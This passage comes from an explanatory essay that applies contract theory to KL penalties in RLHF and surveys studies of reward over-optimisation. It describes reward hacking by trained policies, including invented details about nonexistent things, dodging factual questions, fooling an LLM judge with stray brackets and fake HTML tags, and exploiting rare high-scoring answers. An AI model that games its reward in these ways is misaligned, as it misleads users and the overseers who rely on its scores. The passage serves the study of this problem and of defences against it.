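The KL penalty is a cost of this kind. Suppose that the proxy reward *r* and the true value *V* are jointly normal across the reference policy's answers to a prompt, meaning that both, and every weighted sum of them, follow a normal distribution. As when the response was a single number, multiplying the density by exp(r/β) shifts the average answer without changing the spread. Expected true value rises by

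*Cov(V, r)/β*

where Cov(V, r), the covariance, is positive if answers with higher rewards tend to have higher true value. The KL divergence is *Var(r)/(2β²)*, where Var(r) is the variance of the reward. If each nat does real harm κ, the designer's net gain is

*Cov(V, r)/β − κ·Var(r)/(2β²)*

and the best incentive power is

*1/β = Cov(V, r)/(κ·Var(r))*

The ratio Cov(V, r)/Var(r) is the slope of a regression of *V* on *r*, which is the average increase in true value for each extra point of reward. It corresponds to the best piece rate for a distorted measure, with the KL divergence replacing the cost of effort. If the slope is 1, β should equal κ, as for an accurate reward. If the slope is one half, β should be twice κ. The designer could get the same policy by halving every reward and setting β to κ, so a weak incentive amounts to replacing each score with the best guess of the true value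 behind it.

For example, let *x* be how clear an answer is and *y* how accurate it is, each with a variance of 1. Under the reference policy, clearer answers tend to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.5. The reward is *r = x*, the true value is *V = x + k·y*, and κ is 0.1. The covariance of *r* and *V* is then *1 − 0.5k*.

| Importance of accuracy (k) | Best 1/β | Designer's net gain | Net gain if *V* were the reward |
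|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 2.81 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 5 | 1.25 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 15.00 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 35.00 |

When *k* is 1, the best policy raises clarity by 5 and lowers accuracy by 2.5, so true value rises by 2.5. The divergence is 12.5 nats, which causes harm of 1.25. If the designer set β equal to κ, true value would rise by 5, but the harm would also be 5. In every row except the last, dividing the third column by the fourth gives the squared correlation between *r* and *V*, which is Budde's measure of quality when the KL divergence is the cost.

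When *k* is 3, the formula gives −0.5, which would mean the designer should reward unclear answers. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula gives the same piece rate of *1 − 0.5k*, because with this reference policy each unit of clarity displaces half a unit of accuracy. But they note that when a worker can freely lower measured output, the employer's best rate is zero rather than negative. The same probably goes for a policy, because an answer can be unclear in many ways that do nothing for accuracy. In that case the designer does best not to train on this reward at all.

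A designer could estimate the slope before training by having people carefully judge a sample of the reference policy's answers, but the comparison has to be between answers to the same prompt. Gibbons warns that a division's earnings and the firm's share price may move together only because the business cycle affects both, in which case their correlation doesn't show which actions the earnings reward. Prompt difficulty can similarly affect both the reward and the true value. If a reward model could only distinguish easy prompts from hard ones, its scores would correlate well with true value across prompts but be useless for training, because the policy cannot choose its prompts.

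Of Baker's two features, risk matters much less here, because the policy maximises average reward and is not risk-averse. If a different person scores each answer and their mistakes cancel out, the noise slows learning but leaves the best policy unchanged. But a reward model makes the same mistake every time it scores the same answer, so the policy can learn to give answers the reward model overrates. Suppose the reward is the true value plus a fixed error for each answer, and the two are independent and have equal variance. The slope of true value on reward is then 0.5, and β should be twice κ.

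### When moving the policy does no harm

If κ is zero, the net gain is Cov(V, r)/β. When the covariance is positive, the gain keeps rising as β falls, so the designer should make the incentive as strong as possible, whether the reward is excellent or barely tracks true value. When the covariance is negative, the designer should not use the reward. A moderate incentive is never best. The mechanics' best piece rate was moderate because their effort was a real burden, whereas a KL penalty that doesn't reflect any harm is only a control setting.

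This result relies on the normal distribution, under which the covariance between *r* and *V* stays the same however far the policy moves. For other distributions, expected true value changes with 1/β at a rate equal to the covariance under the current policy. A designer who faces no real harm per nat should therefore strengthen the incentive until that covariance falls to zero.

Suppose the reference policy gives three kinds of answer. Ordinary answers make up 90 per cent, with a reward and a true value of 0. Good answers make up 9.9 per cent, with a reward and a true value of 1. The remaining 0.1 per cent use a trick that earns a reward of 2 but have a true value of −1.

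| 1/β | Ordinary | Good | Trick | Average reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 53% | 43% | 3% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 27% | 60% | 12% | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 1.22 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 2% | 39% | 59% | 1.56 | −0.19 |

True value peaks when β is about 0.35, even though κ is zero. Win rates in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments similarly rose and then fell. But the designer would have had little chance of finding the best β by studying the reference policy, because a sample of 100 answers has a 90 per cent chance of containing no trick, and in such a sample the reward looks perfect.

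A moderate β works here because the trick is rare. Good answers are 99 times as common as the trick under the reference policy. If the trained policy gave both equally often, each trick answer would contribute 4.6 nats more to the KL divergence than each good answer, for only one more point of reward. The trick becomes more common than good answers once β falls below 1/4.6, or about 0.22. If the two had been equally common under the reference policy, the trick would have become more common at any β. A KL penalty therefore does little to prevent faults that are already common under the reference policy, such as needless length.

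### When qualities compete

The builder gave up care for speed as soon as speed earned a bonus. A KL penalty doesn't have this effect by itself. Suppose the reward depends only on clarity, *x*, and accuracy, *y*, is statistically independent of it under the reference policy, so that knowing how clear an answer is gives no information about how accurate it is. The best policy is then

*q(x, y) = π0(x)·exp(r(x)/β)/Z · π0(y)*

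The distribution of accuracy is exactly the same as before training, for any value of β. Strong incentives don't reduce accuracy here, so weak incentives have no loss of accuracy to prevent.

Under a KL penalty, training on one quality lowers another only if the reference policy already tends to trade one for the other. If its clearer answers are also more accurate, rewarding clarity improves both. If clarity and accuracy are uncorrelated, rewarding clarity can still change accuracy unless the two are jointly normal. For example, accuracy might be highest in moderately clear answers and lower on both sides, in which case a strong reward for clarity would reduce it.

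These results describe the best policy, but a real network may not keep its qualities so separate. The same parameters produce both clarity and accuracy, so an update that reinforces one can accidentally disturb the other. The KL penalty does help here, because it penalizes such disturbances and they earn no extra reward.

But a limit on length brings back the builder's problem. Suppose the reference policy spends an average of 500 tokens on explanation and 500 on checking its work, and each amount varies independently with a standard deviation of 100. The reward is 0.01 for each token of explanation, and β is 1. Without a limit, the best policy writes an average of 600 tokens of explanation and still does 500 tokens of checking. Now suppose every answer must have exactly 1,000 tokens, with the explanation varying as before. The 100 extra tokens of explanation come out of the checking, which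 falls to 400. Halving β reduces it to 300. With the limit, a weaker incentive protects the checking, as a fixed price protects the builder's care. Replacing the limit with a penalty per token would also reduce the checking, but by the same amount whether or not explanation earned a reward.

### The claim that neglect is inevitable

The AI agent in Wang and Huang's proof has a fixed budget of this kind. They call its neglect of the qualities an evaluation misses inevitable, whatever the training method, and offer premises that they think no alignment researcher should deny. The agent divides its budget as if it were maximising a weighted sum of qualities. For a quality that the evaluation misses, the weight is

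*(1 − h)·w*

where *w* is the principal's own weight and *h* is a number between 0 and 1 that they call the alignment gap. For a quality that the evaluation covers, the weight also includes *h* times the reward for that quality. Missed qualities therefore always have the lowest weight relative to their true importance.

Suppose an agent has 100 units of effort to divide between two equally important qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it. An equal split gives a total value of 14.1. Now suppose the evaluation rewards only one of the qualities and gives it the same weight as the principal does. With an alignment gap of 0.5, the agent spends 80 units on that quality and 20 on the other, and the total value falls to 13.4. With a gap of 0.9, the split is 99 to 1 and the value is 10.9.

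The proof is valid, but its premises are more open to dispute than Wang and Huang suggest. The budget is the most convincing premise when qualities take tokens, as checking does, but politeness and honesty often take very few. If such a quality is independent of the reward, a KL-penalised policy keeps it at its original level. That level may still be below the ideal, since training on the true value would have raised it, so Wang and Huang's conclusion partly holds. But a stronger incentive doesn't increase the shortfall, so the shortfall gives the designer no reason to weaken the incentive.

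They also assume that the evaluation has fewer dimensions than there are qualities to judge, and they count a reward model that gives a single score as having one dimension. Yet a single score can weight every quality correctly. If the true value and the score are both *x + 3y*, the agent divides its effort ideally between the two qualities. The proof needs the more specific assumption that some qualities earn no reward at all. This is often true in practice, but it doesn't follow from the evaluation being finite.

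The same objection applies to Wang and Huang's argument about agents that use tools. If every pair of tools can interact well or badly, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities to check, one for each tool and one for each pair, and 100 tools create 5,050. Ten checks per tool would be enough for 10 tools but would cover only a fifth of the qualities for 100. They conclude that hacking must get worse as agents gain tools unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools. Checking the final result, such as whether a program works, can catch many bad interactions without listing them, though it will miss harm done along the way.

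Wang and Huang require only that the agent behaves as if it maximised an objective. They propose testing this with the generalised axiom of revealed preference, a condition from consumer theory that rules out contradictory choices across different budgets and prices. Passing the test shows that the agent's choices fit some objective, but not necessarily the one in their proof, in which the agent's weight on a quality the reward misses is always a fixed fraction of the principal's. A policy's treatment of missed qualities comes largely from its reference policy, which may overdo them. For instance, a model that began training with a habit of adding too many caveats could keep using more than the ideal number of tokens on them, though the reward ignores caveats.

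In this model, an agent with no alignment gap already has the principal's goals and always spends its full budget, so it divides that budget exactly as the principal would wish. Evaluation can then only do harm or make no difference, so it is best to use no incentive. Holmstrom and Milgrom's employer faces a harder choice, since some workers do less without performance pay. A designer does too, because a reference policy that already had the right goals would not need the training.

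Wang and Huang's result doesn't depend on an effort cost, so it gives no evidence about whether a KL penalty acts like one.

### Changing the agent instead of the incentive

Recent work in economics looks for remedies other than weak pay incentives. *Misaligned Agents* (2026) explains that stronger incentives on a poorly measured activity would only increase gaming, and that employers can reduce the distortion by choosing the right manager. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, show that when a firm can measure one goal better than another, it may do best to choose a manager biased towards the one it measures less well.

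Designers have a similar choice, because they pick the reference policy. In the example with clarity and accuracy, training with *k* = 1 lowers accuracy by 2.5. A designer who expects this could first fine-tune the model on unusually accurate answers and use the result as π0. The KL penalty would then measure change from the more accurate model. Unlike with weak incentives, the designer could still use the reward at full strength for clarity. But this requires good examples of the quality that the reward misses, which may be as hard to obtain as a better reward.

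Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. A designer can come close to this with a single model by setting β separately for each kind of prompt. If a point of reward corresponds to 0.9 points of true value on mathematics problems and 0.2 on essays, and κ is the same for both, β should be about 1.1κ for mathematics and 5κ for essays. A single β between these values would make the incentive too weak for mathematics and too strong for essays.

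## What experiments show about stronger and weaker KL penalties

A designer who distrusts the proxy reward can raise β to keep the policy closer to the reference policy. Experiments are needed to tell whether this yields more true value, and they are expensive to run with human judges because measuring true value throughout a training run takes a great many judgements.

### One curve for every penalty

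In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this gold model, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels, and then trained policies against the proxies with PPO. They could score a policy's answers with the gold model at any point in a run.

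In most runs they used no KL penalty and simply recorded how far the policy had moved. As the divergence grew, the gold reward rose and then fell. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, the results fitted the curve

*gold reward = d·(α − β·log d)*

Here α and β are constants fitted to the results, not the weights on the entropy bonus and the KL penalty, which use the same letters.

The curve peaks at *d = exp(α/β − 1)*, where the gold reward is *β·d*. The gold reward returns to its starting value at *d = exp(α/β)*, where the KL is 7.4 times its value at the peak. If the fitted α is 0.3 and β is 0.1, the peak comes at 55 nats with a gain of 0.74 standard deviations, and the gain is gone by 403 nats. If β is 0.15 instead, the peak comes at 7 nats and the gain is 0.41. The same α fitted proxies of every size, so the larger proxies, which reached higher gold scores, had a smaller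 β. The formula cannot be right at the start of training, because its slope there is infinite.

Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. They generate *n* answers from the policy and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. The gold reward followed *d·(α − β·d)*, a form they chose from results up to *n* = 1,000 and confirmed at *n* = 60,000. Choosing the best of 60,000 answers moves the distribution by only about 10 nats, and reinforcement learning needed many more nats for a similar gain, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare different optimization methods.

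"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" tests the KL penalty by training a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy reward model of the same size with several penalty weights. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. A heavier penalty made the gold reward level off earlier on the same curve, which the paper compares to stopping the run early. At a given divergence, the penalised runs had a higher proxy reward but no measurably higher gold reward, so the gap between the two was wider.

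We would expect this wider gap if the penalty worked as intended. A policy trained without a penalty drifts partly in directions that add KL divergence without increasing proxy reward. A penalty discourages this drift, so the policy gets more proxy reward per nat. But the penalty makes the policy more efficient only at earning proxy reward, and it did not increase true value in these runs.

If every run follows the same curve, β only decides where on the curve the policy stops. The right β stops it at the peak, but a designer without a gold model cannot tell where that is. A weaker incentive can then avoid the decline after the peak but cannot raise the peak. A weak incentive does much more in the builder's contract, where it protects work that a bonus would destroy.

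Gao and colleagues saw some evidence that the result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. PPO's clipping also slows the policy's movement in every run, with or without a penalty. The researchers don't know why this indirect limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty.

### How much of the gain is real

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with recent small models. They trained Qwen and Llama policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters, each against a Qwen proxy and a Llama proxy that were equally accurate on new data. The gold reward was the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models. Two judges from another model family, Gemma, agreed with the gold reward on about 86 per cent of pairs. All scores were measured in standard deviations of the scores that the models' answers received before reinforcement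 learning.

Their main measure is the capture index,

*1 − (rise in gold reward)/(rise in proxy reward)*

If the proxy reward rises by 2 and the gold reward by 1.2, the index is 0.4, meaning that 40 per cent of the proxy gain has no matching gain in gold reward. Wang and colleagues call this unbacked reward "rent". An index above 1 means that the gold reward has fallen. The training runs used β = 0.005 and lasted 600 steps.

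| Policy | Proxy reward model | Capture index at 4 nats | Capture index after 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Qwen | Llama | −0.14 | 0.43 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.17 | 0.66 |

Early in training most of the gain was real, and in the second row the gold reward rose even more than the proxy reward. The figures at 4 nats are accurate to within about 0.1. By the end, the policies had moved between 112 and 261 nats, and 41 to 66 per cent of the proxy gain was not matched by a gain in gold reward. Wang and colleagues think the Llama policies did worse because they started out weaker, so less real improvement was available from training.

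The gold reward did not collapse, however. In the first run with a Qwen policy and a Qwen proxy, it peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat while the proxy reward kept rising. Wang and colleagues attribute this stability to the KL penalty. In an exploratory run with β = 0.001, the gold reward ended 0.067 below its peak, while in runs with β = 0.01 and β = 0.05 it ended at most 0.007 below its peak.

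These differences are in the expected direction but are weak evidence. The two stronger settings had one run each. In simulations with no real decline, the same calculation gave an average loss of 0.02, and losses elsewhere in the study ranged from 0.00 to 0.10. Even 0.067 is small compared with the final gold reward in the ordinary Qwen runs, which was 1.67 above the reference level. The measure also counts only the fall from a run's own peak, so a strong penalty could score well by preventing the policy from gaining much.

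### Faults that are cheap in nats

Wang and colleagues then asked the policies about 300 nonexistent things, such as laws, towns and novels. The honest answer to each question was that the policy could not verify the item. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen policy invented details in 83 per cent of its answers and the Llama policy in 95 per cent. After training against the Qwen proxy, both did so in 97 to 100 per cent. This proxy had scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 higher than honest uncertainty in the original policies' answers.

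The Llama proxy rewarded displays of diligence, and policies trained against it often explained how to look up a fact instead of stating it. The share of ordinary factual questions they left unanswered rose from 10 to 67 per cent for the Qwen policy and from 21 to 98 per cent for the Llama policy.

A KL penalty with β = 0.005 could hardly have prevented either fault. If the reference policy invents details with probability 0.83, doing so every time adds 0.19 nats of KL divergence, which lowers the reward by about 0.001. The gain in proxy reward was hundreds of times larger. The 0.83 is only a rough estimate, because the researchers took only the most likely answer to each question. But even if the reference policy dodged a question only once in a thousand tries, dodging it every time would add 6.9 nats and lower the reward by 0.035.

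If a dodge scores 0.5 more than a straight answer and starts at one in a thousand answers, β must be at least 0.07 to keep dodges rarer than straight answers. That is about fourteen times the value in these runs. No β is large enough for the invented details, because even an infinitely strong penalty would leave them in 83 per cent of answers. A policy that had moved 112 nats did lose 0.56 of reward to the penalty, but nearly all of that was for other changes.

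Training barely changed one fault, the policy's tendency to adopt a wrong answer that the researchers had suggested in the question. This tendency stayed within 0.09 of its starting level in every combination. The proxies gave about the same reward whether or not the policy adopted the suggestion, although the gold reward was 0.40 to 1.43 lower when it did. The formula for the best policy predicts this result for a quality that is independent of the proxy reward, so only a better reward could have reduced the fault.

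The KL penalty also doesn't depend on whether the reward model can judge the new behaviour. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) counted an answer that the policy produced during training as supported if every token could plausibly follow the preceding text in the reward model's training data. The reward model's preference matched the gold model's for 75.9 per cent of supported pairs but only 58.1 per cent of unsupported pairs, which is not far above guessing. Unsupported answers became more frequent as training went on.

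Their remedy gives every unsupported token the lowest possible value and leaves the values of supported tokens unchanged. In contract terms, it forbids some actions and leaves the rest unpenalised, whereas a KL penalty penalises all movement away from the reference policy at the same rate. They report that it prevented over-optimisation better than the methods they compared it with. A policy can still exploit errors that the reward model makes on familiar answers, such as scoring longer answers too highly.

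### Rare answers with enormous scores

Suppose the reference policy gives some answer once in a million tries. If the trained policy gives it 1 per cent of the time, its probability has risen 10,000-fold, but the KL divergence is only

*0.01·log(10,000) + 0.99·log(0.99) = 0.08 nats*

The logarithm reduces a probability ratio of about 10,000 to 9.2, and the KL divergence weights that term by the policy's probability of giving this answer, which is only one in a hundred. The total divergence is about 0.08 nats. If the reward model mistakenly gave this answer a score of 1,000, the policy's average reward would rise by about 10 points.

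Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove how bad this can get. Their result depends on the tail of the reward distribution, meaning how quickly the chance of a score above *x* shrinks as *x* grows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this chance eventually exceeds *exp(−t·x)* for every positive *t*. Financial market returns are a familiar example, while a normal distribution is light-tailed.

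The theorem covers any heavy-tailed reward distribution with a finite mean. For any average reward, however high, and any KL divergence above zero, however small, some policy achieves more than that reward with less than that divergence.

To see why, suppose the reference policy's chance of an answer scoring above *x* is *1/x³* for *x* above 1. It then scores above 1,000 once in a billion tries. Raising that probability to 1 per cent adds about 15 points to the average reward and produces a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of scoring above a million from one in 10¹⁸ to one in 100,000 also adds about 15 points, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the reference policy's scores were instead normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a gain of 15 points would require at least 112 nats.

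Making scores above *x* appear with probability *c/x* raises the average score by at least about *c*. The KL divergence from the original distribution is at most about *c/x* times log(1/*p*), where *p* was the original probability of such scores. If the original scores have a heavy tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than *x*, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as *x* increases.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that when true value is light-tailed, a policy with almost no divergence has almost the same average true value as the reference policy. The reward can therefore grow without limit while average true value barely changes. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Raising β doesn't help, because the formula for the best policy divides by Z, the reference policy's average of *exp(r/β)*, which is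 infinite at every β when the reward is heavy-tailed.

Lowering β gives much better results when the tails are light. Suppose the reward is the true value plus an independent error, and both have tails thin enough for a best policy to exist at every β. Then *exp(r/β)* splits into one factor for the true value and another for the error, so the average true value under the best policy is the same as it would be without the error. If true value has no upper limit, this average grows without limit as β approaches zero, in line with the covariance formula for jointly normal rewards.

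This result depends on the error being independent of true value. An error that averages zero at every level of true value is not enough. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true value has a standard deviation of 1. Answers with a true value between −1 and 1 have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers have no error. An answer can then score 10 by having a true value of 10, which is ten standard deviations out, or by having a true value near 1 and an error of 9, which is four and a half standard deviations out. Almost every answer with a very high score therefore has a true value between −1 and 1, and selecting for still higher scores does not change this.

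### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked roughly normally distributed. The larger model's scores on 16,000 texts written by a chat model did too, but its scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched directly for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's own texts. Using it 1 per cent of the time would have raised the average reward by about 0.02, but the sequence was so improbable that this would have added 13 nats of KL divergence.

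These results make the worst case unlikely for reward models of this kind, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs. They also don't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues saw, because light-tailed error that is independent of true value would not cause one. Kwa and colleagues think that the error was not independent in those experiments, and that the proxy overrated features that the gold model disliked. Alternatively, OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

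Limiting the reward to a fixed range removes heavy tails but can introduce a new error. For example, a stock-trading system with capped rewards would have no reason to avoid enormous losses. With an unlimited reward and a fixed β, Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both reward and divergence than to find the policies with high reward and almost no divergence. They worry more about developers who adjust β during training to hold the divergence at a target. Once a policy reaches that target, it can still raise its reward by making its exploits more extreme and its ordinary answers worse.

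### Charging for the ratio instead of its logarithm

The χ² divergence (chi-squared) averages the ratio π(y)/π0(y) itself over the trained policy's answers and subtracts 1. If the policy gives the one-in-a-million answer 1 per cent of the time, the divergence is about 100, because the ratio is 10,000 in one case out of a hundred. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that this is the better quantity to penalise.

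They measure how good a proxy is by its correlation *r* with true value under the reference policy, and say that reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy leaves true value below the reference policy's level. With each gain counted in standard deviations under the reference policy, they prove that

*gain in true value ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)·χ²))/r*

In these units, the proxy is *r* times the true value plus *√(1 − r²)* times an error that is uncorrelated with true value under the reference policy. Changing the policy can raise the average of this error by at most *√χ²*, so any proxy gain beyond *√(1 − r²) · √χ²* must come from true value.

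If the correlation *r* is 0.9, the proxy gain is 1 standard deviation and χ² is 1, then true value must rise by at least 0.63 standard deviations. If χ² is 100, as with the one-in-a-million answer, no improvement is guaranteed unless the proxy gain exceeds 4.4 standard deviations. The penalty weight that maximizes this guaranteed minimum is proportional to *√(1 − r²)*, which is 0.44 for a correlation of 0.9 and 0.8 for a correlation of 0.6.

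The penalty should therefore be stronger when the proxy is worse, as in contract theory, even though moving away from the reference policy does no harm in itself. When reward and true value were jointly normal, the designer had no reason to choose a moderate incentive if such movement was harmless. Laidlaw and colleagues assume much less about how the errors behave away from the reference policy, and a moderate incentive guards against the worst case. The designer still has to know *r*, and would overestimate it from a sample that lacked the rare tricks.

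Laidlaw and colleagues' other change is to compare the policy with the reference policy by their occupancy measures, which record how often each ends up in each situation and what it does there. A KL penalty on actions compares the two policies' choices at each step, and in tasks with many steps, small differences can add up to very different outcomes. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy rewarded for saving on insulin gave only slightly less at each step, but the patient's glucose ended far outside the healthy range. They cannot compute the divergence between occupancy measures directly, so they train a second network to estimate it.

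The experiments tested the penalties in five settings. In a traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, and a policy trained on it alone made its cars block the motorway on-ramps so that traffic already on the motorway moved freely. In a pandemic simulation, the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions. In a grid world, a robot meant to water tomatoes also earned reward for standing where all the tomatoes appeared to be watered. The other two settings were a glucose task and a language model with a small proxy reward model and a larger gold one. The figures are median true rewards over five runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands, and higher is better.

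| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as on actions | 16.94 |

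In every setting, training without a penalty was far worse than not training at all, so the penalty helped much more here than in Gao and colleagues' runs. For glucose, nearly all the further improvement came from penalising occupancy instead of actions, and χ² added little. In the pandemic simulation, a KL penalty on the situations alone did best, at −10.24. When a language model writes one answer to one prompt, there are no later situations, so the two kinds of penalty are the same and only the choice of divergence can differ. There χ² beat KL by 0.13, less than the spread between KL runs. The evidence is therefore stronger for occupancy penalties than for χ², and occupancy penalties matter most for AI agents that act over many steps.

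The table uses the best penalty weight for each method, which a developer without access to true value could not choose this way. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that the χ² and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of weights, which may matter more in practice than a slightly better result at the best weight.

### When developers drop the penalty

Developers no longer agree that the KL penalty is necessary. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026), the GLM-4.5 and Olmo developers left it out of their 2025 recipes for tasks where a program checks the answer, so that the policy could move further from its starting point. The Kimi developers kept it to make training more stable.

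Ackermann and colleagues tested when it is safe to drop the KL penalty. They trained two small Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, with two kinds of reward for correctness. One came from a program that compared the final answer with the right one. The other came from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that was given the right answer and scored the response from 1 to 5. The table gives accuracy on new problems.

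| Policy size | Who checks the answer | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | program | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 1.5 billion | program | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 0.5 billion | language model | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5 billion | language model | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When the program did the scoring, the KL penalty made no difference to the larger model and made the smaller one worse. When the language model was the judge, the penalty helped both models and kept the larger one from collapsing. Without the penalty, policies learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. This matches the economics of weak incentives, which predicts that weakening an incentive hurts when the measure is good and helps when it is poor.

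The last column shows the paper's own method. It penalises the squared size of the training gradient, which steers the policy towards parameter settings where small changes hardly affect the reward. The reasoning is that similar answers should have similar true value, so a sharp peak in the proxy reward is probably a mistake. In one experiment, the method lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

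The gradient penalty also beat the KL penalty with learned reward models. On general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference answers was 26.3 per cent before reinforcement learning, 44.2 per cent after training without a penalty, 52.8 per cent with a KL penalty and 59.2 per cent with the gradient penalty. Ackermann and colleagues tuned the strength of each method. Their theory assumes continuous actions and a smoothly changing true value, neither of which strictly holds for text. They also warn that the gradient penalty would not steer a policy away from a broad region where the proxy is wrong. A reward model's general bias toward long answers could create such a region.

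Training favoured the easier questions even with the program's reward, which the policy could not fool. On harder mathematics problems without a penalty, accuracy on the easiest fifth of questions rose from 87.0 per cent at step 250 to 87.9 per cent at step 1,000, while accuracy on the hardest fifth fell from 15.2 to 14.3 per cent. With the gradient penalty, accuracy rose on both. The result without a penalty resembles the builder who neglects care for speed, although here the reward measured every question correctly.

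Ackermann and colleagues also tested resetting the reference policy. In theory, resets have the same effect as a smaller β, but no β matched them when a 1-billion-parameter model learned to summarise Reddit posts. The resets raised its win rate from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent, though a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gained nothing. They argue that continuing to train after the reward levels off, before each reset, moves the policy to flatter regions where the proxy is more accurate. If so, the formula for the best policy is incomplete, and gold reward does not depend on divergence alone, though it seemed to in Gao and colleagues' runs.

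Another alternative is to penalise a network's internal activity. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, noticed that the drop in the total size of the activations across a language model's final layer grows during reinforcement learning and is largest in answers that hack the reward. They penalised changes in this drop. On general instructions, GPT-4 preferred their 8-billion-parameter model to one trained with plain PPO in 68 per cent of comparisons, preferred the plain PPO model in 12 per cent, and judged the rest ties. Against PPO with a KL penalty the figures were 51 and 20 per cent, and against PPO with a length penalty 58 and 16. The narrower margins suggest that the KL and length penalties both helped, and that the KL penalty helped more.

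### Penalties or better measures

The GSM8K experiments varied the reward and the penalty on the same task, so their effects can be compared directly. Replacing the weak language-model judge with the program raised the smaller policy's accuracy from 20.7 to 52.1 per cent without any penalty. Keeping the judge and adding the best penalty raised it to 41.0 per cent. The larger policy reached 72.9 per cent with the program and 67.8 per cent with the judge and the best penalty. A KL penalty alone recovered about a tenth of the accuracy gap between the judge and the program for the smaller policy, and three-quarters for the larger.

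Most tasks have no such program, so the realistic way to improve the measure is to train the reward model on more data. Wang and colleagues used best-of-64 sampling, which involves no reinforcement learning and moves the distribution by at most 3.2 nats. They found an average capture index of 0.42 for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs of answers, 0.25 for 20,000 pairs and 0.17 for 80,000. Every proxy selected from the same number of answers, so the reduction in unbacked reward came from the better measure and not from a weaker incentive. Gao and colleagues also found that more data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. Below about 2,000 comparisons, their proxies hardly did better than guessing.

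Wang and colleagues also compared several remedies for the Qwen policy trained against the Qwen proxy. They measured how often the Gemma judges preferred the trained policy's answers to the original policy's. Ordinary training with the KL penalty scored 0.666, and adding a length penalty lowered this to 0.604. They had used short pilot runs to choose a length penalty that kept answers near their original length of about 240 tokens, but over the full 600 steps answers shrank to 152. For this policy the gold reward rose slightly with length, so the penalty removed useful text along with the padding. Rewarding the lower of two proxies' scores scored only slightly higher than the length penalty, at 0.614, and lengthened answers to 728 tokens.

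Training on the gold reward scored 0.757. This requires a gold judgement for every answer, so the experiments also tested spot checks. The program replaced the proxy score with the gold score for a random share of answers and subtracted a fine if the unbacked reward was above a set tolerance. The experiments held constant the product of the share and the size of the fine.

| Share of answers checked | Size of fine | Win rate against the original policy |
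|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.666 |
| 2% | 50 | 0.672 |
| 5% | 20 | 0.709 |
| 20% | 5 | 0.714 |
| all | none | 0.757 |

The economist Gary Becker's model of deterrence predicts that these fines should work equally well, because an offender who is indifferent to risk cares only about the average fine. The best policy also depends only on the average. But training uses small batches, and a fine of 50 on a few answers dominated the updates where it occurred. Checking 5 per cent of answers without fines scored only 0.680, so most of the gain at that rate seems to have come from the fines.

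A penalty can partly make up for a weaker judge when better checks are expensive. Using a gradient penalty, Ackermann and colleagues trained against a weaker, cheaper judge and matched the accuracy they got from a stronger judge without the penalty.

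## Whether the designer faces a trade-off between rent and distortion

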